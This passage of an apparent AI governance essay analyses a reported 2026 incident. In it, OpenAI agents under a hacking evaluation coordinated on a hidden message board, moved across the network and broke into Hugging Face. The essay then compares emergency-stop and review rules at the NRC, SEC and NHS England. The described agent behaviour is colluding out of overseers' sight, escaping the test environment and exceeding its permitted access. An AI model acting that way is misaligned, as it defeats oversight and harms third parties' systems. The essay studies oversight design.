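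A report divided by subject could also have missed the danger in the July incident, which came from several things in combination. A cybersecurity specialist might have described the model's hacking skill accurately, someone working on training might have noticed that agents were leaving each other notes, and a third person might have noticed that many of the test's tasks seemed impossible. (ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.) Jain, as the common superior, could have someone write the combined account, and the SAG has members from several departments who might ask for one. OpenAI has not said publicly whether anyone now has that job.

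The reorganisation cannot explain the failures of May, June and early July, because the team was still in place then. It also did not stop OpenAI from reaching its conclusion about Astra on 6 August, about a week after the reported break-up. Any harm to the reports would probably appear later and be harder to notice.

### Unclear authority or misread evidence

One explanation for the missed chances is that nobody had clear authority to stop the tests. The best evidence is that OpenAI promised in its plan of action to "clarify decision rights" in such incidents, including the rights to pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. The promise suggests that the rules were unclear, although companies often promise clearer rules after an accident, whatever caused it.

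The word "advised" in OpenAI's account of 27 June suggests the same. People who advise usually leave the decision to somebody else, perhaps here the researchers running the test. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff determined that the evaluation did not need to stop, which would mean that they had the authority to decide and used it. As of August, people paged by OpenAI's monitoring system can end an experiment, but that doesn't settle whether they could in June.

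OpenAI's staff did stop things, which counts against unclear authority as the explanation. On 5 July, the day they found the intrusion, they shut down a server that many research jobs used. On 20 July they ended ExploitGym soon after looking into the alert. OpenAI's report doesn't describe anyone who wanted to stop a test but lacked the power, or who asked to stop one and was refused. If such a person came forward, the case for unclear authority would be much stronger.

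The other explanation is that people who could have stopped the tests misread the evidence. This fits 27 June well, when the responders knew that agents were using a channel nobody had given them to communicate and move around the network, but still judged that the test could continue. The models' task in ExploitGym is to break into things, with some safeguards switched off, so the responders may have taken alarming activity in the logs as a sign that the test was working. They may also have been used to such incidents, since Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

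A similar misreading seems to lie behind the restart on 7 July. Staff who underestimate a model will tend to blame the server for an incident. The responders found an intruder with administrator rights and repaired the hole, as a security team normally would. With a human intruder, that might have been enough for a while. But the company then put the same kind of agents back to work on the same kind of tasks, with the same incentives to look for another way out. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents came from weak internal controls and models that improved faster than the company expected.

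Neither explanation accounts for one detail in OpenAI's report. The responders knew about the message board on 27 June, yet the report says that on 5 and 6 July its existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Even after nine days, the most important fact about the agents had not reached the people deciding how to respond, so they can't have misread the evidence.

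OpenAI comes close to this diagnosis when it writes that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security analyst who sees a network scan and a researcher who sees an odd trick by an agent may each reasonably think that the rest is the other department's responsibility. Unclear authority could make this worse, because people who don't know who decides also don't know whom to tell.

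So misreading is the better explanation for 27 June, and lost information for 7 July. Unclear authority probably contributed, but it has the least direct evidence. These judgments benefit from hindsight. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its responders received that spring and correctly dismissed, and without that number it is hard to judge how bad their mistake was. The company wrote only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which is a weaker claim than The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

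### Whether a chair's emergency power would have helped

Suppose the chair of the SAG had been able in June to order any model shut down at any hour. On 27 June, someone would first have had to phone the chair, and the staff on call had little reason to, because they thought a stop was unnecessary. If they had phoned, the chair would have relied on them to explain the logs and would quite likely have accepted their advice.

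There was also time for committee review, because the break-in began about two weeks after the alert. In the hypothetical Saturday-night case, the full committee needs nine hours to meet, which is less than 3% of two weeks. The SAG could have considered the matter at an ordinary meeting, and again the following week, if anyone had put it on the agenda.

A lower threshold for stopping would have helped more. Pausing a test over a weekend wastes some computing time and annoys a few researchers. Using the earlier figures for pausing one suspicious activity, a 1% chance of serious harm would justify a pause, and the responders had already established that the activity was real. OpenAI's later thirty-minute rule would probably have required them to pause, because they could not have dismissed the alert as false. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more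 than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The company made that estimate knowing what to look for, so it is probably somewhat optimistic.

The restart on 7 July was a better opportunity, and a committee should have reviewed it. If the shutdown of 5 July had counted as a provisional halt on the agents as well as the server, the tests would have stayed off until the SAG reviewed them. Members from alignment and security would have sat in the same meeting and might have asked what the agents had been doing on the server, and a responder might have mentioned the message board. The outcome isn't certain, because a committee that only checked whether OpenAI had repaired the known flaws would have approved the restart, and the agents would have found the unknown one. But the review would have delayed testing by a few days, and the restart was the last decision anyone at OpenAI is known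 to have made about the tests before the break-in.

The attack on 11 July was the sort of emergency that a chair's power to act alone is for, but the power would have been useless because OpenAI did not know it was under way. If OpenAI had known, a chair who acted within the first hour could have prevented much of the damage. A committee that took nine hours to meet would have missed most of the attack, because the agents needed under 13 hours to get from one foothold to control over much of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

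The decisions in August did not require such a power. The evidence about Astra built up over several days, and the company reached its conclusion in an evening and published it the next day. Whoever took part, the ordinary process was quick enough once they had the evidence.

OpenAI has since worked to shorten the delay between an order to stop a model and its effect. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every research job running a model, can halt any of those jobs, and stops the models' output if the system itself fails. According to Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter plus vite*, one reason for building it was an alert that had not led to the expected stop. With such a system, the staff would have found the last copy of the research model before 29 July.

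The company is also building a system to end a test automatically if the people paged do not respond within a short time. This would cover the absence of a decision-maker without giving anyone new authority, but it would not have stopped the test on 27 June, because the staff did respond.

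## The US nuclear regulator: a chair's emergency power in use

Since 1980, US law has let the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use the whole commission's powers alone in a nuclear emergency. The NRC licenses and inspects the country's civilian reactors. Its emergency rule is much more explicit than anything in OpenAI's or Anthropic's safety policies, but it has still caused a serious dispute. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, directed the agency's response for nine weeks, and neither his colleagues nor Congress could be sure whether he was using the emergency power.

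Five commissioners normally decide together. Congress gave them equal responsibility and authority and set the quorum at three. The President appoints them with the Senate's consent and picks one as chairman, who keeps that role as long as the President wishes. The chairman has one vote, like the others, but also manages the agency's staff.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A year later President Jimmy Carter asked Congress to accept a reorganisation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In the accompanying message, the White House (1980) argued that the full commission could not deal quickly with emergencies or speak with one voice to the public and the civil authorities. The law also barred the commissioners from delegating their emergency authority to one member, so they could not have put one of themselves in charge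 during the accident even if all five had agreed that they were too slow.

Carter gave little evidence for this point beyond saying that "experience has shown" it. He also cited three studies, but the findings he highlighted dealt mostly with everyday management. The commission of inquiry into the accident, led by John Kemeny, found that the commissioners and the chairman were unclear about their respective roles. A study the NRC had paid for described five equal commissioners dealing separately with office directors, who ran "independent fiefdoms". Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that nobody had defined the authority of the chairman or of the executive director, who manages the staff. GAO's testimony on the plan, *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980*, concluded that if Congress kept the commission, it should strengthen the chairman to make daily operations more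 efficient.

The findings Carter chose are good evidence that the NRC needed a manager. They are weaker evidence that one person would handle an accident better than five, because they don't cover how the commissioners made decisions in the first hours. But the legal ban on delegating was clearly a defect, and Carter's plan removed it.

The plan left it to the five commissioners to set policy, make general rules and judge individual cases, on the ground that this work needs collective deliberation. Hamilton had divided the work of government in much the same way.

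### What passes to the chairman

Section 3 of the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980) transfers to the chairman all the commission's functions in an emergency concerning "a particular facility or materials licensed or regulated by the Commission". These include declaring the emergency, responding to it, issuing orders, setting specific policies, advising the civil authorities and the public, and directing and coordinating action.

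This power is much wider than a provisional halt. The chairman can presumably order a reactor to shut down, but section 3 does not limit the orders to shutdowns, so a chairman might also allow a plant to do something that normally needs the commission's approval. The chairman also both declares the emergency and uses the resulting powers, a combination that the Roman procedure for appointing a dictator avoided.

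The chairman may delegate all or part of the emergency authority to another commissioner or to the staff, for example when ill or on a long flight. Anthropic's policy does not provide for such delegation when one of its two decision-makers is unavailable.

The commission keeps some control through decisions it makes beforehand. The chairman must follow its policy guidelines even in an emergency, and Carter expected the commissioners to approve plans for various contingencies in advance. But the line between their guidelines and the "specific policies" that the chairman may determine is unclear. In ordinary business, the commissioners can settle such doubts by majority vote. Section 3 applies "notwithstanding" the section that gives them that vote, so they might not be able to use it to take back an emergency matter.

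During the emergency, the chairman must inform the commission of any actions "to the maximum extent possible under the emergency conditions". Afterwards, the chairman must give the commission a "complete and timely report". Neither duty has a deadline. The commissioners have no vote on ratifying the chairman's actions, and the authority does not expire after a fixed period. Section 3 also does not specify who decides that the emergency is over.

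A safeguard outside section 3 allows any NRC employee to go directly to any commissioner if they think somebody is mishandling a critical public health and safety problem. The other four commissioners therefore don't have to rely on the chairman for all their information.

### Was it an emergency?

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. At 9:46 that morning, the NRC's operations centre went into "monitoring mode" and stayed in it until 16 May.

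The NRC neither licensed nor regulated Fukushima. James Inhofe, the senior Republican on the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, asked Jaczko in a letter of 6 April to explain how section 3 could apply (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, 2011). Jaczko's congressional staff had told Inhofe's office that he invoked the emergency powers when monitoring mode began, partly because the tsunami might reach American plants. Inhofe replied that this threat had ended the same day. He knew of no warning Jaczko had given any American plant since then, and Jaczko had repeatedly told the public that the plants were safe.

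Inhofe also objected to the secrecy. His staff first heard about the emergency powers on 28 March, more than two weeks after the earthquake. On 30 March they asked the offices of the other four commissioners, and all four said Jaczko had never told the commissioners he meant to use such powers. Inhofe worried that the agency had lost the benefit of the other commissioners' experience, and he gave Jaczko two days to reply.

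The Office of Edward Markey (2011), a Democratic congressman, defended Jaczko in December 2011. It cited NRC guidance that gives the chairman "sole discretion to determine when to declare an emergency". The guidance establishes who may declare an emergency, but it does not obviously let the chairman treat an accident at a foreign plant as one. Markey's office also pointed out that an earlier chairman had apparently used emergency powers to direct the agency's early response and policy review, and it maintained that Jaczko had kept his colleagues fully informed.

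The precedent was the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to *Why was Jaczko asked to resign?*, a post on Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog that was very hostile to Jaczko. No NRC facility was hit that day, but the agency's General Counsel at the time had accepted that the chairman could use the emergency powers. The comparison is only partly convincing, because after the attacks the NRC was trying to secure American plants that it licenses, whereas the damaged reactors in 2011 were in Japan. The General Counsel who advised Jaczko conceded that extending section 3 to such events "could be debated".

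### What the Inspector General found

The NRC's Inspector General, an internal but independent investigator, reported on the dispute in June 2012. Journalists took the report mainly as a victory for Jaczko on this point. The Associated Press (2012) reported that the Inspector General had upheld his declaration of an emergency. World Nuclear News' *Jaczko probe concludes* explained that Congress had intended the powers for accidents at American plants, but that Jaczko's use of them followed precedent.

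That October, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2012) concluded that Jaczko had not exceeded his authority, but that he had never declared a section 3 emergency. He didn't need to, because as the agency's principal executive officer and official spokesman he could already direct the staff's response and talk to the public about it under section 2 of the plan. He would have needed section 3 to make a policy decision alone that affected the plants the NRC licenses, and he had made no such decision.

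This is probably the best legal answer, since it doesn't require treating a Japanese reactor as an American one. But for nine weeks nobody outside Jaczko's office could be sure which power he was using, and he did not answer clearly when a commissioner, members of Congress and the Inspector General's investigators asked him. The plan did not require a declaration, and the Inspector General found no NRC procedure that did.

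The omission mattered because Jaczko owed his colleagues a complete report when the emergency ended only if he was using his emergency powers under section 3, not if he was managing the staff in the ordinary way. The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that without a declaration the commissioners were less able to hold him to that report, or to the duty to keep them informed.

On the second duty, the Inspector General found that Jaczko had made reasonable efforts to tell the commissioners about his actions, through briefings and written and oral updates. The commissioners' offices had told Inhofe that they never heard he was claiming emergency powers. These accounts could both be true, because Jaczko may have described each action to his colleagues without explaining under what authority he took it.

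Jaczko answered in *Statement of NRC Chairman Gregory B. Jaczko* that he had acted within his authority throughout and that the investigation had found "nothing new of substance". He had already announced that he would resign once the Senate confirmed a successor.

### The wider quarrel with his colleagues

The dispute over Fukushima was part of a longer conflict. All four of Jaczko's fellow commissioners, including a Democrat whom President Obama had appointed, wrote to the White House to complain about him. The House Oversight Committee's *A Crisis of Leadership* (2011) quotes their charge that he had "intimidated and bullied career staff". The committee's Republican staff wrote the report, so its harsher judgments should be read with some caution, but the Inspector General later confirmed much of it. He identified more than fifteen occasions when Jaczko's behaviour towards senior staff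 or commissioners did not support open discussion. Nobody he interviewed would have hesitated to bring Jaczko a safety concern, but some senior officials avoided him and might have limited what they told him.

The clearest example for a safety committee is a paper that the staff sent to the commissioners in July 2011, with a task force's recommendations on what American plants should learn from Fukushima. The two most senior managers had added their own view of how to carry out the recommendations. Jaczko had the paper withdrawn and told the staff to remove that view. The commissioners eventually got the information, partly by talking to the managers, but they told the Inspector General that the final covering memorandum was of no value to them.

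Jaczko had an argument for this, because the plan makes the chairman responsible for developing policy proposals. When the plan went through Congress in 1980, a House committee took "developing" to mean guiding and shaping the proposals, while a Senate committee thought the chairman should only pass them on. Carter, who had submitted the plan, told the investigators that a chairman should forward the staff's recommendations unchanged and state any disagreement separately. Two former chairmen had worked that way.

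The operations centre left monitoring mode in May, and after that no one could have called the situation an emergency. Jaczko withdrew the paper two months later using his ordinary powers, so strict limits on a chair's emergency power would not have prevented it. The episode is more worrying for review after an emergency, because colleagues judging the chair's actions need a full account from the staff, and in this case the chair managed the staff who wrote it.

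Politicians disagreed about how much of this was Jaczko's fault. At a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing in July 2012, published as *NRC Policy and Governance Oversight* (2013), the Republican chairman, Fred Upton, called collegiality "a critical safeguard" against bad policy made by one member. Henry Waxman, the senior Democrat, blamed politicians who had second-guessed the commission and encouraged the quarrel. Both may be right, since outside scrutiny exposed a real weakness in the rule but also gave each side in the commission an audience.

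### How Congress changed the rule

Congress first tried to limit the chairman through a spending bill. In July 2011, the House passed *H.R. 2354*, which would have stopped the chairman from ending NRC programmes without a majority vote. The bill's provisions on the NRC did not mention emergencies. That December, Lee Terry, a Nebraska Republican, introduced a bill on the agency's governance.

In May 2012, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5325* (2012) included a notice rule for emergencies. This version would have required the chairman to notify only the two committees that control the agency's budget, not the other four commissioners. According to the accompanying House report, the purpose was to make the use of emergency powers more transparent.

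Terry kept pressing for a permanent law. In support of a later version of the proposal, he complained that nobody had defined "emergency" and that the chair had no duty to give notice of one. He accused a former chairman of declaring an emergency "without telling anybody" and using it for political ends. That accusation is hard to reconcile with the Inspector General's finding that Jaczko made no declaration. Jaczko's successor, Allison Macfarlane, opposed the notice rule as "too burdensome". Her objection has some force on the first day of a real accident, when a chair has more urgent work than writing to Congress, but a short notice need not take long.

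The rule became law on 16 December 2014 as part of the spending act for 2015. It also applies in every later year without renewal by Congress. The U.S. Code's *Notification and reports by Chairman* sets out its terms, and PolicyRisk's *Notification and Reports by Chairman*, a copy updated in April 2026, still lists it. The final version added the other commissioners and two more congressional committees to those who must receive the first notice. The last column of the table applies the deadlines to 2011, assuming that Jaczko was using section 3 for as long as monitoring mode lasted.

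| Stage | 1980 plan | 2014 law | In 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No set notice | Within one day, notice with reasons to the other commissioners and four congressional committees | By 12 March |
| During | Inform the commission as far as conditions allow | Report to the four committees at least once a week | About nine reports |
| End | No set notice | Notice to the four committees within one day | By 17 May |
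| Afterwards | Complete and timely report to the commission | Copy to the four committees within one day after the commission receives it | No fixed date |

With this rule, Inhofe's staff could have learned of the emergency powers on 12 March, sixteen days earlier than they did. The other commissioners would have had the reasons in writing.

But the assumption behind the last column may be false. The duty to give notice begins only when the chair starts "performing functions under the authority of section 3". If Jaczko was using his ordinary powers, as the Inspector General concluded, he could have done the same things under the new law without notifying anyone. The law may also give a chair who dislikes scrutiny a reason to describe an emergency response as routine management.

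The 2014 law also does not define an emergency, although the dispute began over what counts as one. Terry's second bill, the *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reorganization Plan Codification and Complements Act* (2013, on LegiScan), would have revised the scope of the chair's emergency authority, but it never became law. The agency's regulation, in the copy on FindLaw, refers to an emergency "involving an NRC Licensee", which seems to exclude an accident abroad unless an American plant is also in danger.

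### What a company could copy

The most useful lesson for an AI company is to require the chair to announce any use of emergency power. In the invented case, the chair who orders the model off forty servers at 11:20 p.m. could send the other four members a two-line message with the time, the order and the rule that allows it. The NRC's one-day limit would be far too long, since the full committee can meet nine hours after the alert. The company should also avoid the gap in the 2014 law by requiring the message whenever the chair stops a model without a vote, whichever power the chair claims to use.

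A company also needs to decide whether the power covers events elsewhere. Suppose its chair had learned on 21 July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and feared that the company's own test environment had the same weakness. A rule about "an incident involving our models" would not clearly allow the chair to pause the tests that night. A better rule would cover danger from the company's own models, wherever the warning came from. An equivalent rule for the nuclear regulator would have let its chair act after Fukushima on American reactors with a similar flaw, but not hold emergency authority for nine weeks over a foreign accident.

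AI companies could easily let any employee approach any member of the oversight body, as NRC employees can approach any commissioner. They could also easily adopt Carter's view that the chair should pass on the staff's advice unaltered. The right to approach other members matters most where the person who acts alone also runs the staff. Because the NRC's chairman runs the staff, the role is closer to that of a chief executive who also chairs the safety committee than to that of the chair of OpenAI's SAG, who only advises. A SAG chair with emergency power would have less control than the NRC's chairman over what colleagues learn, though the chief executive would have more.

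Other parts of the NRC's system are much harder for a company to reproduce. The law sets the chairman's power and its limits, so neither the chairman nor the other commissioners can rewrite them during a dispute. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive has the final say on changes to the Preparedness Framework unless the Board intervenes. Companies do have the advantage of being able to adopt in a week the kind of notice rule that Congress took almost four years after Fukushima to pass. But a company could drop the rule just as quickly, perhaps just before the chair would have had to follow it.

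The commissioners' independence matters even more. Jaczko's four colleagues could write to the White House about him because he had not appointed them and could not dismiss them. Each also hired and supervised a personal staff. SAG members serve one-year terms and owe their places to the company's leadership, so a member who accused a powerful chair of abusing an emergency order might not be reappointed. Directors or trustees from outside the company are better placed to complain, if somebody tells them what happened.

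The NRC's critics could also compel answers, or at least embarrass the agency if it refused to give them. Staff read tens of thousands of pages and interviewed fifteen NRC employees for the House Oversight Committee's report, and the Inspector General investigated separately. A company's board can order a similar inquiry, but the company usually controls what outsiders may see, apart from what the law requires it to report. The company also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since its chair may be deciding whether its own product launch goes ahead, whereas the NRC's chairman decides about reactors that other people own.

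## How a committee or board can review and reverse the decision

Jaczko's colleagues on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could complain about his response to Fukushima, but the law gave them no vote on ratifying it and set no date for his authority to lapse. Some other public bodies give members a vote afterwards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and NHS England, which leads the English health service, let one or two people use the whole board's powers in an urgent case, then bring the decision back to the board.

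### Two procedures for urgent decisions

The SEC's commissioners normally decide together. Under a rule that eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, dates to March 1977, one commissioner at a time serves as duty officer and can use nearly all the commission's powers, but not the power to make general rules. The chair designates the duty officer, and the job rotates weekly among the other commissioners when feasible. After considering a staff recommendation, the duty officer acts on matters he or she considers too urgent to wait for a meeting, and immediately reports the action to the commission's secretary.

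The other commissioners then ratify the action, which the SEC calls affirming it. According to FindLaw's copy of the rule, the staff either circulate the matter to them in writing or put it on the agenda at the earliest practicable date. Until the commission directs otherwise, the duty officer's action counts as the commission's own.

NHS England (2012) requires more people to take part. The February 2026 version of its standing orders lets the chair and chief executive together use powers reserved to the board, but only after consulting at least two non-executive members, who sit on the board without being employees. The chair and chief executive must then report what they did to the next formal meeting, in public, for ratification. Royal Papworth Hospital's *Board of Directors Standing Orders* contain almost the same rule but do not require a public session. At RDaSH, another health trust,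 the *Reservation of powers to the board of directors and scheme of delegation* says that only the board can ratify urgent decisions by its chairman.

The SEC's duty officer can act alone in an emergency, while NHS England's procedure is closer to a very small committee. Neither body limits its officers to stopping actions.

### Consultation before acting

Consultation is the only one of these safeguards that can prevent a bad decision rather than correct it afterwards. The officer usually consults colleagues by phone, which takes as long as they need to answer and understand the problem. In the Saturday-night case, the chair might reach both London members and have their views by 11:40 p.m. The model would keep running while they talked, so a company could let the chair order the halt first and call afterwards, but the calls should come first when the committee can't undo the step.

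Under the NHS rules, the chair and chief executive choose whom to consult and may go ahead despite two objections. Suppose two of the other four members of a five-member committee would object. A chair who consulted two members at random would miss both objectors one time in six, but a chair who knew the members' opinions could avoid them every time. A company could prevent this with a weekly rota of members the chair must call. The SEC leaves consultation entirely to the duty officer.

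NHS England's emergency power looks less necessary because its board can also approve urgent items by email. A third of the members must agree, including the chair, an executive and another non-executive, with non-executives in the majority. Non-executives must outnumber executives on the board, so it has at least fifteen members when all seven executive posts are filled. A board of fifteen needs five approvals. The emergency procedure already involves four people, so one more reply could turn an action by two officers into a decision of the board, which would not need to be ratified later.

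A five-member safety committee with a quorum of three can vote once the chair has two other members on the phone who have read the logs.

### An appeal by one member

At the SEC, any one commissioner can require the full commission to review a duty officer's action that the commission has not yet affirmed. The duty officer can also require this review, which is useful if they acted quickly and now have doubts. People outside the commission have a narrower right. For example, if the duty officer suspends trading in a company's shares, a person harmed by the suspension is entitled to a review. The rule sets no deadline for completing the review, and the action remains in force in the meantime.

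The British bodies make it harder to reopen a decision. A member of NHS England's board who wants to rescind a resolution less than six months old needs the signatures of three colleagues, and a director at Royal Papworth needs four. If the attempt fails, generally only the chair can propose the same thing again within six months. These rules keep a board from arguing about the same hospital budget at every meeting, but they would work badly in an AI incident. If a five-member safety committee ratified a halt on Sunday and one member found new evidence on Tuesday, Royal Papworth's rule would require every member to sign before the committee could reconsider.

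Allowing any single member to appeal does little harm, because an appeal only compels the committee to meet. Suppose, as before, that each member judges independently and is right 80% of the time. If the chair wrongly leaves a dangerous model running, at least one of the other four members will recognise the threat 99.8% of the time. If the chair correctly dismisses a false alarm, at least one will demand an unnecessary meeting 59% of the time. That's a lot of meetings, but each takes only an hour or so. These figures assume that all four members see the logs in time to appeal.

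The right should also apply when the chair does nothing. The SEC's rule mostly concerns actions, and a chair who reads an alert and ignores it has taken none. A company could fix this by sending every serious alert to all the members and letting any of them call the urgent session.

The company also has to decide whether a decision stays in force during an appeal. The SEC keeps every action in force, which would be right for a halt, since one member who doubts the halt shouldn't be able to switch a suspect model back on just by appealing. An appeal against a release should suspend it, because otherwise customers would be using the model before the committee had discussed it.

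### Ratification at the next meeting

Under all these procedures, the officer's decision stands until the board considers it, so how long it stands without review depends on when the board meets. NHS England's board must meet at least four times a year, and if it held only four evenly spaced meetings, an urgent decision could wait three months. However, the secretary or chair can call a meeting at short notice, and four other members can demand one. The SEC's "earliest practicable date" is stricter but sets no specific deadline that anyone could enforce. An AI company could set a deadline in hours, such as the 8 a.m. call in the Saturday-night case.

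Neither the SEC nor NHS England specifies what happens if the board refuses to ratify. The SEC can direct that the action no longer stand, but only from then on. A hospital may already have paid the supplier. If the committee at an AI company refuses to ratify a halt, the engineers switch the model back on. Refusing to ratify a release may accomplish almost nothing, because the committee can't undo what customers have already done with the model. Ratification is therefore a weaker check on an officer who can release models than on one who can only order reversible halts.

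The people who took the decision may also vote on whether to reverse it. At NHS England, a meeting is valid with a third of the members present. If there are fifteen members, five are enough, and four of those could be the chair, the chief executive and the two non-executives they consulted. The chair would preside, have a second vote in a tie, and have the final say on what the standing orders meant. Nothing in the rule excludes the people who took the decision, although a meeting that small is unlikely to decide anything controversial. A safety committee could let the chair present the evidence and answer questions, but have someone else preside and leave the chair out of the vote.

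It would also help for the committee to vote separately on whether the chair acted reasonably on the evidence at 11:20 p.m. and whether the model should be off now, since a ratification vote tends to combine the two. If the cause turns out to be Friday's forgotten test, the committee should lift the halt and still approve of the chair's decision to order it. With only one vote, the committee might keep a needless halt in place to avoid embarrassing a colleague, or criticise a chair who was right to be cautious.

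### Automatic expiry

Under an expiry rule, the officer's authority or order ends at a fixed time unless the committee renews it, so nobody has to act to end it. The order remains in force until that time. The committee can defeat the rule's purpose by renewing out of habit.

The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a remedy for the habitual renewal of emergency powers in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A president could use the powers alone for only a week or two, after which a simple majority of Congress could extend them for two months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. As the threshold rose, a smaller minority could end the emergency by voting against an extension.

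The scheme works less smoothly in a small group. On a committee of five, Ackerman's four steps become two, because a simple majority and 60% both require three votes, while 70% and 80% both require four.

A more serious problem is that ending a halt restarts the model. Ackerman worried about governments that detain people and never return to normal, so it made sense for emergency measures to lapse whenever support for them weakened. If a safety committee applied the same rule to a halt, it would eventually need four of its five votes to keep a suspect model off, and two members could switch it back on against the wishes of the other three. This would nearly reverse the best rule in the earlier worked example, which required four of the five members to agree before the model could keep running.

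A company can still use rising majorities to limit the chair's authority. The chair's power to give new orders without a vote could end after a day unless three members voted to extend it for another day, and further extensions could require four votes. A halt already in force would continue until the committee decided about it. Rising majorities would also suit exceptional permissions, such as letting a security team use an unreviewed model to fight off an attack. The committee might require three votes for the first day, four for the second and all five for any longer period. If a vote fell short, the model would be turned off.

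### What OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can reverse

A higher board can reverse a decision even if the group below it is satisfied with it. At OpenAI, this is mainly the job of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board chaired by Zico Kolter. Part of the SSC's authority comes from two agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both reviewed OpenAI's restructuring plan before it took effect in October 2025 and obtained commitments in return for not objecting.

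Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the SSC can require protective measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The nonprofit and the company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' gains. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists largely matching commitments.

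OpenAI's chief executive cannot rewrite these terms the way the Preparedness Framework can be changed. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and the nonprofit must notify the Attorney General before it materially changes the committee's authority. But the agreement applies only to the nonprofit and the Attorney General, so a committee member who was outvoted by colleagues or ignored by the company probably couldn't enforce it in court.

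The committee holds the power to halt a release, and neither agreement gives Kolter the power to do so alone. The September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority is not public, so outsiders can't tell how many members must vote or whether the chair may act between meetings. It is also unclear whether an "effective approval right" means that a launch must wait for the committee's approval or that it can go ahead unless the committee objects.

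The agreements are clearest about the SSC's power over releases. They also let it oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment", which may well include a power to stop training or internal use, but neither agreement says so explicitly. This matters because the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release.

Kolter has given the best public evidence of how the committee uses its authority. In November 2025 he declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release. In May 2026 he testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. According to Not For Private Gain, he said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested" a delay, and that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed models many other times. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

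This is evidence that the SSC does more than approve what the company sends it. It also weakens the claim by Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because nobody had seen it impose its values on the company. But Kolter did not describe the models, the length of the delays or the reasons for them. A delay that executives accept without argument is little evidence of what they would do if the committee ordered them to cancel a launch worth billions.

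### Part-time members, shared directors and missing staff

*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, whose authors come from two advocacy groups, called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, partly because of the SSC's power to halt a release. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain doubted that the SSC could use that power well, because the committee's members were part-time, nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, and the group could find no public evidence of staff dedicated to oversight.

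Part-time membership matters more when the committee is reviewing an incident than when it is reviewing a planned launch. If Kolter and his colleagues need another week to read the results for a launch, the launch is delayed and the company loses a week of sales. But a model already in use may keep running while they spend a week reviewing an incident involving it.

The overlap between the boards was almost complete. When O'Brien interviewed Kolter, the other three members of the SSC also sat on the company's board, and in July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer. Shared directors have the advantage of hearing the company's news directly, and their legal duty to consider only the mission removes some of the conflict on paper. But a director who approved an ambitious launch schedule at a company meeting may find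 it hard to judge a few days later, as a member of the SSC, that the schedule was reckless.

OpenAI promised that by late October 2026 a second director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, announced on 9 September in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. His appointment would fulfil the promise if he does not also sit on the company's board. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The committee has therefore gained an expert who is unlikely to assume that all is well, though he can't replace a staff by himself.

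Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the company's answer on staff in the same trial. Asked whether the nonprofit employed people for AI safety research, he replied that the company does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". This is a reasonable argument against building a second research laboratory, but it does not answer the criticism. A committee that checks the company's conclusions needs a few people who can read the underlying data and who don't report to the executives under review. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the company also did not respond when a reporter asked for details of the safeguards for independence.

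The nonprofit seems able to solve the staffing problem itself. Its agreement with the California Attorney General requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. But most of the directors who would make the demand would also receive it, and employees on loan from the company would presumably go back to their old managers. The committee would be more independent with even three or four analysts it hired directly than with thirty borrowed from the company.

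The SSC seems to work as a check on planned releases but remains unproven for emergencies. Critics may be underestimating the committee, since the company could have given it staff without announcing that.

### Anthropic's review of past decisions

Anthropic sometimes starts using a powerful new model internally between two of its Risk Reports. It promises that the next report, months later, will discuss how it decided to do so and whether the decision still looks reasonable given new information.

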